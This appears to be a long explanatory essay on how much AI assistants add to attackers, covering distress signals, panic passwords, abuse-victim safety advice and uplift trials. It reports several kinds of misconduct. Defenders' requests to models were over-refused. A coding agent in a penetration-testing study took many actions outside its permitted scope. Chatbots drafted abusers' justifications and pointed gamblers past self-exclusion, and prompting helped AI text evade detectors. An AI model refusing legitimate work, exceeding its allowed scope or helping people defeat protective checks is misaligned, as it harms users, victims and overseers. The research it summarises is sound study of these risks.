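A list of the signs that give away a certain decoy product is more specific than a general explanation but less specific than identifying a particular decoy. It doesn't reveal where any decoy is, but it helps an intruder recognize every copy of the product. *Rouxii* shows how much such a list can add even when the intruder already has the evidence. The signs came largely from published research, so for someone willing to read that research, the list adds less than the jump from 19% to 97%.

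Owners have good reason to care about these signs, because a decoy that everyone recognizes gives them false confidence. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that found 7,605 decoys on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated for at least 31 months. An assistant can tell owners to install updates, change default settings and hire someone to test the result. People who build or test decoy software need the signs themselves, so refusing to share them will sometimes hinder their work.

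Someone who asks the assistant to identify decoys may say that the owner has authorized a security test. The agents in *Rouxii* received a similar assurance in their prompts, and anyone can write one. The assistant can suggest asking the owner, who knows which machines are fake. That works for most honest testers, but not for those whose job is to find out whether an attacker could identify the decoys.

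The rule also assumes that the hidden device is there for protection. A driver may fear that someone has hidden a tracker in their car to follow them. The assistant should help that driver look for the tracker and find support, even though a car thief could tell the same story, because a person in danger has much more to lose than the owner of a stolen car.

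## Distress signals and safety advice for people facing abuse

A company can announce that it uses decoys and still keep their locations secret, but it is harder to withhold any details of a distress signal meant for strangers. The person in danger and whoever is nearby must know the signal, but the aggressor should not recognize it. Publicity that reaches bar staff and passing drivers will also reach aggressors.

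### A code phrase on a poster

In venues that run the Ask for Angela scheme, a customer who feels unsafe on a date can ask at the bar whether Angela is working. Staff should understand this as a request for help and reunite the customer with friends, call a taxi or contact the police. According to Screenshot Media's *Is the Ask for Angela scheme a fraud?*, Hayley Crawford launched the scheme in 2016, and it has since spread to countries including Canada and the Netherlands. The BBC reports that thousands of British venues take part.

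The Ask for Angela website says the phrase is "not intended to be a secret code" but a way to ask for help without having to explain the situation. Venues put up posters about it, which an aggressor can also read. It is unclear how many customers know the phrase.

In November 2024 the BBC secretly filmed at 25 London venues that ran the scheme, and staff at 13 of them did not pick up on the code word, according to The Morning Advertiser's *Hi, is Angela working?* (2025). Even if the BBC chose typical venues, the sample is so small that the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Jess Phillips, the British safeguarding minister, had also tested the scheme undercover around the country and told the BBC, "I have always found the response wanting," The Independent reports. A Tyla reporter who tried ten bars in Manchester found that some handled the request impressively,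 but that there was no consistent approach to training.

The best result comes from the scheme's own website, where Ask for Angela's *Praise for Birmingham venues after undercover tests* (2025) reports that a plain-clothes police officer visited several venues around Christmas and that all of them responded properly. The visits came soon after the BBC's investigation, when managers had good reason to remind their staff about the scheme.

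The failures in these checks were the staff's, because the BBC's two researchers were posing as a couple on a date and nobody was trying to stop the request. A bar worker who had been at three participating venues between 2018 and 2024 believed that many were "just ticking boxes", according to the BBC's *Ask for Angela*. The BBC's *I asked for Angela* found that more than 30 councils now expect or demand the scheme when they decide on alcohol licenses, which gives venues a reason to put up the poster whether or not they train anyone.

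Such checks cannot show how often aggressors recognize the phrase. An aggressor who recognizes it could keep their date away from the bar. But once trained staff have heard the request, it matters much less whether the aggressor understood it, because staff can step in immediately and in public.

### A gesture for video calls

The Canadian Women's Foundation launched the Signal for Help on April 14, 2020, when people isolating at home depended on video calls. McGill University's *Signal for Help Campaign Launches to Help People Experiencing Gender-Based Violence* (2020) describes it as a silent way to ask family, friends or colleagues to check in safely. The person tucks a thumb into the palm and folds the fingers over it. The gesture needs only one hand, so the other can hold a phone, and unlike a text message, it leaves no digital trace. According to LBBOnline's *Signal for Help*, it was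 researched before the launch to check that it did not conflict with other hand signals.

Three months after the launch, 33% of Canadians said they had seen information about the signal, and 96 of 1,509 people surveyed, or about 6%, had used it or seen someone use it. *The Signal for Help* (Governor General's Innovation Awards, 2023) gives later figures of 41% and 9%. These figures don't show how many people who used the signal got help.

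Sometimes the gesture has clearly worked. In November 2021, a kidnapped 16-year-old in a car in Kentucky made it to other motorists. One driver called the police, who stopped the car and arrested the kidnapper, according to Shelter Movers' *The Canadian-made Signal That Can Save Lives*. The domestic violence coalition PCADV considers such signals valuable when people use them mindfully, but warns that as the signals become popular, people need to know when not to use them.

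A helper who recognizes the signal also needs to know how to respond. The Canadian Women's Foundation's *16 Days of Activism Against Gender-Based Violence* (2021) reports a national poll in which 64% of people knew a woman who had experienced abuse. Yet only one in six were very confident they would know what to say or do about sexual or emotional abuse, according to Best Ads on TV's *Be a Signal for Help Responder*. The foundation has since developed training for people who might see the signal.

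A rough calculation shows how much each problem matters. Suppose that one stranger can see the gesture, and that

chance of help = share who know the signal × (1 − share who know it × chance the aggressor sees it) × chance the stranger acts effectively.

This assumes that aggressors are as likely as anyone else to know the signal, and that an aggressor who sees and recognizes it always prevents help. As an example, we can combine the Canadian figure of 41% with two invented ones: the aggressor sees the gesture one time in five, and a stranger who recognizes it acts effectively half the time. The chance of help is then about 19%. If no aggressor had ever heard of the signal, the chance would rise only to 20.5%. If instead strangers who recognized it acted effectively nine times in ten, it would rise to 34%.

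Secrecy matters more if the aggressor is watching closely. When the aggressor always sees the gesture, the chance of help starts at 12%. Keeping every aggressor ignorant of the signal would raise it to 20.5%, and better helpers would raise it to 22%. But no campaign can teach the signal to strangers while hiding it from aggressors, so training helpers is the more practical improvement whether or not the aggressor is watching closely.

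### Passwords that only appear to obey

A panic password seems to do what an attacker demands but secretly raises an alarm. Some home security systems, for example, give the owner two codes that switch off the siren, one of which also alerts the alarm company. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner asked when a panic password still works against an attacker who knows all about such systems.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker is assumed to know how the scheme works but not the victim's passwords. The attacker can also watch what the victim types, demand several attempts with a different password each time, and make the victim write down all the passwords so that the attacker can pick one at random.

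Whether two passwords are enough depends on what the attacker wants. A burglar who forces an employee to open an alarmed building wants to avoid setting off the alarm. Making the employee enter both passwords would certainly set it off, because one of them is the panic password. The burglar does better by making the employee write down both and choosing one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. With four panic passwords, the burglar's chance of avoiding it would fall to one in five. Clark and Hengartner think even a 50% risk of capture would deter most burglars.

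A robber at a cash machine has a different aim, to get usable cash. If the panic password makes the machine issue marked banknotes, the robber can demand two withdrawals with different passwords, one of which must produce ordinary notes. Clark and Hengartner propose a scheme called 2P-lock, which locks the account for longer than the robber can wait if anyone enters two different passwords within a set period. Any two different passwords must trigger the lock, because if only the panic password did, the robber would learn which password was which and could punish the victim.

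However, 2P-lock can fail if the robber knows that the victim made an ordinary withdrawal a few minutes ago, because a lock after the next password then reveals that it was the panic one. The robber can also still pick one of the two passwords at random.

Locking does not stop someone who can wait. Clark and Hengartner give the example of a person voting online under pressure from an employer, a union representative or an intrusive partner. A lock might even help the coercer prevent the victim from voting. The victim needs more panic passwords than the coercer could demand. In a scheme called 5-Dictionary, the real password is five words from a standard dictionary, and any other five dictionary words form a panic password. Anything else produces an ordinary error message.

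A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10 billion trillion such combinations (25,000⁵), so the victim can keep inventing new ones without revealing the real one. The error messages catch typing mistakes, since a misspelled word usually isn't in the dictionary. Without them, a voter who mistyped a word could cast a vote that doesn't count without knowing it.

| Situation | What the attacker wants | Do two passwords survive repeated attempts? | Stronger design |
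|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an alarmed building | No alarm at all | Yes | Several panic passwords |
| Robbery at a cash machine | One withdrawal of unmarked notes | No | 2P-lock |
| Online vote under pressure | One vote that counts | No | 5-Dictionary |
| Access to private files, with false data as the decoy | One look at the real files | No | An endless supply of convincing false data, which nobody knows how to produce in general |

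All these designs fail if the attacker can force the victim to reset the password. Clark and Hengartner therefore recommend that people set and change important passwords in person, somewhere free of coercion. They tested none of the designs on users. *The password you hope you never use*, a later survey of 281 people, found that respondents saw a use for passwords that signal distress in critical public systems and in personal accounts such as banking. A survey of opinions can't show whether frightened people would remember which password to enter.

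The method can be public because each user has a secret key. Ask for Angela has no key, since everyone uses the same phrase. Two friends can create a key by agreeing on their own phrase for "call the police", and they can change it if someone finds out. An abuser may know that people make such arrangements without knowing the phrase these friends chose. A stranger would not recognize it, so a private phrase can complement a public signal but cannot replace it.

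### Plans that an abuser must not discover

An abusive partner has more time than a robber, often knows the victim's passwords, and may live in the same house. Advocates therefore help each victim make a safety plan, a strategy for staying as safe as possible in their particular circumstances. PCADV warns that what is safe for one person may be unsafe for another. A plan may include a second phone, a new email account, or a way to collect evidence without the abuser noticing.

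General advice about these precautions is public. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organization, publishes a technology safety plan that anyone can read online. But whether a particular person has a second phone, where they keep it, and when they plan to leave are private. Their protection depends on the abuser not knowing these facts, just as a hidden car tracker depends on a thief not knowing whether the car has one or where it is.

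But unlike a car thief, who can move on to any of thousands of other cars, an abuser has one target and can search for weeks. An abuser who reads that victims often keep a second phone may start looking for one, so general advice does help abusers slightly. It may also teach a victim who has never heard of safety planning that there is a less dangerous way to leave. Since the advice is already easy to find, withholding it would mostly hurt victims who don't know what to search for.

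The quality of safety advice matters especially for people facing abuse, because ordinary security advice can endanger them. Changing a password or removing a tracker may alert the abuser that the victim has found out, provoke violence, or destroy evidence.

### How well assistants advise victims

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues gathered 193 questions about partners who use technology to spy on or harass someone. The questions came from research literature, Reddit and Quora. They asked them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for abuse victims, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers checked 268 answers to victims' questions against guidance from organizations such as the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV).

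They found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe to some degree. The share they judged unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, a chatbot built for victims. The usual fault was a missing warning. In 88 cases the answer should have included advice to avoid alerting the abuser, and in 80 it should have included a warning that making changes could lead to escalation. Some advice was useless, such as hiding one's internet address to get rid of spyware already on the phone.

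The researchers had told GPT-4o to prioritize the victim's safety, so a victim who typed only the question might have received a worse answer. They also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate the assistants' advice. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following it, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers the researchers considered perfect and the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect, so this is a weak test, but it gives no reason to think victims can spot a dangerous omission.

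A second study compared assistants with the places where victims would otherwise look for advice. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In September 2025 they put these to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialist chatbots, Ruth and HopeChat. Two coders looked for harmful advice, such as telling someone to block the abuser or reset a phone without first considering the consequences.

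| Source of advice | Answers, pages or threads checked | Share with damaging guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Five assistants | 250 | 19.6% |
| Relevant web pages found through Google | 236 | 17.3% |
| Relevant Reddit threads | 30 | 13.3% |

The Reddit figure amounts to four threads, so the table does not show that forums are safer. It also does not show that assistants were much worse than web pages. Tabassum and colleagues found that general-purpose assistants more often turned a recommendation into concrete steps, which is useful when the advice is sound but dangerous otherwise. The rate of faults was lower than in Prakash and colleagues' study, but this does not necessarily mean that assistants improved, because that study also marked answers as unsafe for leaving out warnings.

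Sometimes a victim asks for something that may hurt them. *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tests one such request. A woman's boyfriend wants to track her location, and she asks for help writing a letter that apologizes for having refused and promises to comply. The researchers gave seven models eight versions of this request in each of nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese.

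The researchers consider refusal part of a protective answer if the assistant also points out the controlling behavior, tells the woman she is not to blame and leaves the decision to her. This seems right if she believes what the letter says about her. But someone might know that the demand is abusive and want an apology to get safely through the night. An assistant that declines should therefore ask whether she is in danger and help her think about what to send, instead of ending the conversation.

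### Questions from the abuser's side

Prakash and colleagues' 193 questions included 54 that could have come from an abuser, such as a request for working iPhone spyware. All four assistants could help perpetrators. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these questions, but the researchers graded only six such answers from each, so the fraction is very uncertain. The prompt for GPT-4o introduced every questioner as a victim, and an abuser could make the same claim. The assistants often treated parental control software as legitimate because app stores sell it, although someone can use it to spy on a partner.

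*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) reports a larger test by the three researchers who wrote about the apology letter. In December 2025 they sent each of six assistants 1,600 requests to write messages in which an abuser justifies tracking, threatening or harassing someone online. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1%, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

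The researchers then tested 300 pairs of requests that differed only in how they described the victim. When the victim was a partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers chose these requests partly because the assistants had already complied with similar ones, so the multiples do not describe typical use. In the full test, Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests about a spouse or live-in partner and one of 320 about a stranger. Most of its failures involved tracking and monitoring.

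When the researchers added a short preamble about European law on violence against women, all six assistants refused nearly every request, so they could evidently recognize the harm once the preamble pointed to it.

The test covered only writing an excuse for tracking a partner, not helping to find the partner's hidden phone. Still, an assistant that treats monitoring as an ordinary matter between spouses may make the same mistake when asked to help find the phone. There is also informal evidence about stalking. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, chatbots gave advice when the charity asked how to stalk someone or send harmful posts without being traced. One suggestion was to use a second phone, which a victim may also use to stay safe.

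### Helping without knowing who is asking

An assistant should explain Ask for Angela and the Signal for Help to anyone, because both fail when too few helpers know them. It should also say that staff may not recognize the phrase, and that a customer should then say plainly that they need help. The assistant should answer just as fully when people ask how to respond to the signal. An aggressor who asks would learn little that isn't already in the posters and videos.

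The assistant can also repeat widely published safety advice, but it should organize that advice around protecting the victim, since warnings about a victim's safety are of little use to an abuser. Before suggesting any change to a phone or account, it should ask whether someone else could be watching the device or reading the conversation, and suggest a safer device, such as a computer at a public library. If a person thinks there is a tracker in their car, the assistant should warn that removing it could alert whoever put it there and destroy evidence. It can then explain how to check the car and record what they find.

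Long answers can overwhelm the people they are meant to help. The survivors in Prakash and colleagues' survey complained 71 times that the advice was overwhelming, most often about Ruth, which began every answer with a standard introduction. One or two urgent steps and the number of a domestic violence hotline may help more than a complete guide. Specialists can ask about the abuser's past behavior and adapt the plan, though not everyone can reach a suitable specialist. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialize in technological abuse.

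The assistant should decline to help search for a particular person's precautions. For example, someone might write, "My wife has a second phone. Where would she hide it?" A victim doesn't need the answer, and it could expose the wife if she is being abused. The assistant should also decline when a user describes a partner's new bank account, absences and deleted messages and asks whether the partner is planning to leave, because putting these facts together could reveal an escape plan. It should be as firm when the person is the user's wife as when the person is a stranger, even if the user claims to be the real victim.

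Some people with good reasons for asking will not get the help they want. A parent may want to find a teenager's second phone because an adult is using it to groom the child. The assistant can help the parent talk to the child and contact the police or a child protection service, but that may take longer than a search.

An assistant should still give people who fear that a device is following or recording them general instructions for finding it, as it should for the driver who suspects a hidden tracker. Sometimes an abuser will use those instructions to find a recorder that his partner hid to gather evidence. When someone asks about recording an abuser, the assistant should warn them that the abuser might find the device, and suggest speaking to an advocate before they hide it.

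## What tests show about assistants' advice

An abuser looking for a hidden recorder can ask an assistant or use a search engine. If the search engine gives the same instructions, an assistant's refusal hardly hinders the abuser, and it fails people who fear that someone is recording them. The case for refusing therefore depends largely on uplift, which is how much the assistant adds to ordinary sources. Researchers have measured uplift mainly for weapons and computer intrusion, so the results apply to everyday defenses, such as bicycle locks, only by analogy.

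### Comparing an assistant with a search engine

In an uplift trial, researchers usually recruit people who lack some skill and divide them at random into two groups. One group can use an assistant and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same tasks, and ideally the graders don't know who had the assistant. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Without the internet-only group, researchers would credit the assistant with things people could have found without it.

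One such trial tested a model that Amazon had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 non-experts planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model and in plans revised with it. Only the improvement in radiological plans met that standard.

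The experts also judged the model's instruction to be at least equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. Yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift, because people with only a search engine had written plans that scored nearly as well. An excellent answer can still add little, so a test that only grades answers cannot measure uplift.

The standard was so strict that a modest improvement could fall short of it. The scores are experts' guesses, because nobody carried out a plan. They describe the model before Amazon trained it further and updated its filters. After those changes, the model no longer met the standard.

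### Written answers and laboratory work

Two trials with models from mid-2025 reached very different results, apparently because one set written and computer tasks and the other set physical ones.

The first study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), compared how accurately novices did biology tasks with AI models and with only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered hard biology questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds but little biology, worked on longer computer tasks under one condition or the other. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI were about four times as accurate as people without it, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times.

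On three of the four question sets that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

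*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got safety training, equipment and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. About half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their usual safety filters.

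In the trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the results can't rule out that AI cut the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The AI group did seem to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the group without AI. AI seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they cannot rule out that it made no difference.

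In a post for the evaluation organization METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most novices evidently failed for some reason other than a lack of knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. The models also frequently suggested the wrong pieces of DNA for a task that required particular ones, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

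### When the assistant can do the work itself

Breaking into a computer network takes no manual skill, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps instead of just describing them. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people with penetration testing experience each spent eight hours attacking a copy of the same test network. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use a coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model.

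| | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security problems demonstrated, average | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Testers who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

People and the agent together got further than either usually did alone. The tester with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the best score came from someone working without it. When the agent worked alone, it found 22 problems but never got into the internal network.

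The last row of the table matters for anyone who relies on an agent to respect limits. Every tester who used the agent had told it which machines they were allowed to attack, but there were still 505 forbidden actions. Four testers accounted for 87% of these, and 11 of the other 16 had at least one.

These testers already had experience, so the result shows that uplift can be large for people who know enough to direct an agent and check its work. It does not show how much beginners would gain. Trials that recruit only novices would miss this uplift, along with attacks that need no skilled person, such as those by the agents that defeated weak memory protections without knowing the designs.

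### What the trials suggest about everyday defenses

Although none of these trials involved a bicycle lock, a disability claim or a bank's fraud check, they show a useful pattern. Assistants helped most with tasks done entirely by reading, writing or using a computer, and least with tasks that required people to work with their hands over many weeks. The studies of feigned ADHD fit this pattern, since ChatGPT's advice seemed to help students more with questionnaires than with tests that measured their performance.

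Assistants are therefore probably a greater threat to a defense that someone can get past by filling in a form or rewriting a text than to one that takes practice to beat. Some physical defenses, such as a difficult lock, take practice, like the laboratory work for which instructions were not enough. But an assistant's description of the Kia method might have been enough for some teenagers to steal a car.

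The volunteers in these trials differ from real offenders, who may give up sooner or try much harder. The baseline is also becoming less realistic. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the internet-only group to avoid the AI summaries that Google now puts above its search results, but ordinary people in late 2026 don't search that way. An assistant adds less when a search engine already shows the same AI-written explanation, but the two together may still add a great deal to what people could find in 2020.

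### The value of scattered records

Trials compare what people achieve but do not usually separate the ways an assistant might have helped. One way is aggregation, or gathering scattered information in one place. American judges had to consider its effects before the web existed.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered whether journalists could see the FBI's record of Charles Medico's arrests, charges and convictions. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee had asked only for the parts that were matters of public record. According to the Committee, which lost the case, the FBI had released the files of Medico's brothers after they died but refused to release his.

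The journalists argued that a list of arrests could not be private if each arrest was already public. The Court held that a person could have a privacy interest in the list even after losing one in each arrest, because of the work it would take to compile it. Someone without the FBI's file would have to search courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country, and hardly anyone would. The records therefore had what the Court called "practical obscurity", which a single computerized summary would destroy. The Court weighed this privacy interest against the purpose of the freedom-of-information law, which is to show citizens what their government is doing. A private man's criminal record reveals little about that.

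The decision was unanimous. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called it a "strikingly broad victory" because it covered criminal records of this kind in general, not just Medico's.

The Court could protect practical obscurity by letting the government keep one file closed. That remedy does not work against an assistant with a search tool, which can assemble a new file from public pages whenever someone asks. Making those pages secret would do more harm than good in many cases, because reporters and researchers also depend on combining public records, often to expose people who don't want the records combined.

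### Identifying anonymous writers

People who write online under a pseudonym also rely on practical obscurity. One comment may mention a city, another a profession and a third a conference, and a patient investigator could work out from these details who wrote them. Most people have assumed that nobody would take the trouble.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much effort it now takes to identify people from what they write online. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of what each user had written, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25. In nearly all the others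 it gave no name. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

By comparison, a hypothetical investigator who charged $50 an hour and needed four hours would cost $200 per person. The researchers emphasize that the agent uses the same clues a skilled human would notice. But the agent costs less, and practical obscurity has always depended on how much such work costs.

The 67% is probably too high for most anonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and may reveal more in their comments than people who are trying to hide. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%. The researchers also tested a method that compares large collections of profiles and names someone only when it is very confident. At a setting where 99% of the names were right, it matched 45% of Hacker News accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, while an older technique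 without language models matched 0.1%. In a test of linking the same person's comments across Reddit communities about films, it found only 2.8% of the matches at the same level of confidence.

One test did involve people whose identities Anthropic had tried to protect. The company removed some identifying details before publishing interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. The researchers believe it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, but they had to judge this themselves because no answer key exists.

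Wrong identifications are also dangerous. Lermen and colleagues argue that an agent probably won't make more wrong guesses about careful writers than about careless ones, but will make fewer right ones. In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person for about 7% of accounts. If it did the same with more careful writers and correctly identified only 10% of them, about four in ten of the people it named would be innocent strangers. Someone trying to retaliate against whoever wrote an anonymous complaint would quite often target the wrong person.

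This is the clearest measurement of what aggregation can do, because every clue was already public. It probably overstates how much aggregation helps someone get past a lock or a test. A name the agent proposes is easy to check by comparing the person's public profile with the other clues. But instructions pieced together from a manual, a video and two forum posts may contain a mistake that nobody notices until the attempt fails, as the novices in the laboratory found.

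The people most at risk include those who ask strangers for help because they cannot safely ask anyone they know, such as abuse victims who post on Reddit. An abuser who suspects their partner wrote such a post already knows many of the details, and so needs far less help than the agent had.

### Asking how to get past a check

Other tests use direct requests for help in avoiding a control. Most tests measure only whether the assistant answers. A complete test would also measure whether the answer is correct and specific, and whether someone who follows it succeeds.

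The widest recent test concerned gambling. Britain's Gamstop and Germany's Oasis let people bar themselves from all licensed online gambling in their country. These schemes protect people from a decision they may later make in a weaker moment, and they work less well for someone who knows where to find a casino outside the scheme. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes how reporters questioned seven assistants in ten European countries. In some questions they asked only for the casinos with the biggest bonuses, and in others they asked for sites that skip identity checks or ignore self-exclusion.

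The assistants recommended casinos without a European license in three-quarters of their replies. All seven recommended them when asked for casinos outside Gamstop. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini named unlicensed sites in every country when asked how to avoid self-exclusion or identity checks, while Claude was the most likely to name none. Some assistants added warnings or encouragement. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* reports that Meta AI called checks on where a gambler's money comes from "a bit of a buzzkill".

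The casinos that the assistants recommended were often in fact unlicensed. ChatGPT suggested ten casinos to a user in Greece, and the reporters found all ten on the Greek regulator's blacklist. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behavior and had done so, offering factual information and lawful alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with the lists the reporters describe, unless the company counts a list with a warning as factual information.

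The investigation did not compare the assistants with a search engine, and unlicensed casinos advertise so heavily online that a search might have found the same sites. The recommendations also don't show that anyone who had barred themselves from gambling went on to gamble. But the replies to ordinary questions about bonuses are worrying even if a search would have been just as helpful, because the assistants directed people to unlicensed casinos when they had not asked to avoid any safeguards.

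Ernst, Rupp and Simbeck tested whether prompting can help AI-written text evade detectors. For *You Can't Detect Me! Using Prompt Engineering to Generate Undetectable Student Answers*, they had GPT-4 answer 15 assignments for a master's course and ran the answers through three free detectors in 2025. With a plain request, the detectors labeled 95% of the answers as machine-written. The researchers then tried eight other prompts. When they told the model to write like a student and avoid detection, the detectors still caught 93%. With the most effective prompt, the detectors labeled 86% of the answers as human-written.

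Each percentage comes from 45 judgments (three detectors on 15 answers), and the researchers ran each request only once, so small differences mean little. The fall from 95% detection to 14% or less is too large to be due to chance. But the answers that passed were less polished and resembled the writing of younger students, which a teacher might notice or mark down. The researchers tested only machine-written answers, so the results don't show how often the detectors flag work that students wrote themselves.

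The study also does not show that an assistant gives good advice about evading detectors. The researchers designed the requests themselves, drawing on earlier research, and GPT-4 followed them. A student who only asked GPT-4 to avoid detection got almost no benefit. Someone had to know what to ask for, although that knowledge is easy to pass on.

Banks' fraud checks are harder to test from outside. *FinGuard* (2026) includes invented test questions in which fraudsters or ordinary customers ask how to evade a bank's risk controls, some of them disguised to look harmless. These questions can show whether a model answers. Checking whether its answer would get a payment past a particular bank would require that bank's cooperation, because the rules are secret and a confident answer may be wrong.

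Of these tests, only the feigned ADHD studies both got advice from an assistant and tried it against the check it was meant to defeat. The advice helped only somewhat, and counting how many assistants answered would have suggested a larger problem.

### Refusing the people who defend networks

An assistant can also err by refusing people it should help, which researchers call over-refusal. Computer security is a good field for measuring this because defenders have to discuss the same programs and techniques as attackers.

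*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, 6.6%.

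Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The assistants refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the words alone predicted refusals poorly, and a statistical model that used the overall meaning of each request did much better. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the assistants were reacting to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and could not tell from this resemblance who was asking.

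The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were defenders or mentioned the competition, compared with 11.6% of requests from students who gave no reason. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. An assistant has good reason not to believe a claim that anyone can type, but much less reason to treat an honest explanation as worse than none, because that teaches honest people to stop explaining.

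The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because people may be more likely to explain themselves when a request is sensitive. When the researchers removed the explanations from requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, but they describe doing this with requests that the models had refused, so the rate could only go down. The models refused 50% of requests that had both an alarming word and an explanation, but that figure appears to be based on about ten requests, judging by the other percentages.

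No attackers were among the people asking, so Llama's low refusal rate may reflect either better recognition of defenders or a willingness to answer everyone. The models are also two years old, so 12.2% should not be taken as an estimate for the assistants of late 2026. The problem Campbell and colleagues identify for automated defense may last longer. A student can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but an agent protecting a network at night may leave the job undone.

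Together with the gambling investigation, the study suggests that assistants' caution depends heavily on the subject. Models were cautious about requests that used hacking terms, even when the purpose was defense, while other models recommended casinos to people who said they wanted to avoid a safeguard. The tests used different models and were run at different times, so the contrast may partly reflect those differences. But it is also what one would expect if developers had put most of their effort into preventing a few conspicuous kinds of harm.

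### Effects outside the experiments

No study described so far shows that a defense in everyday use became weaker because assistants explained it. The findings on Kia thefts and software flaws are about publication. The evidence on assistants consists only of experiments with volunteers, counts of their answers, and reasoning from cases like those.

Even a real effect could be hard to see. If thieves use a trick in 1,000 thefts a year and assistants add 30 more, the increase would be hard to notice, because chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 32 in either direction. The Kia thefts stood out because the rise was so large and sudden. If assistants slightly weaken a thousand small defenses, the total harm could be considerable without a visible jump in the figures for any one of them.

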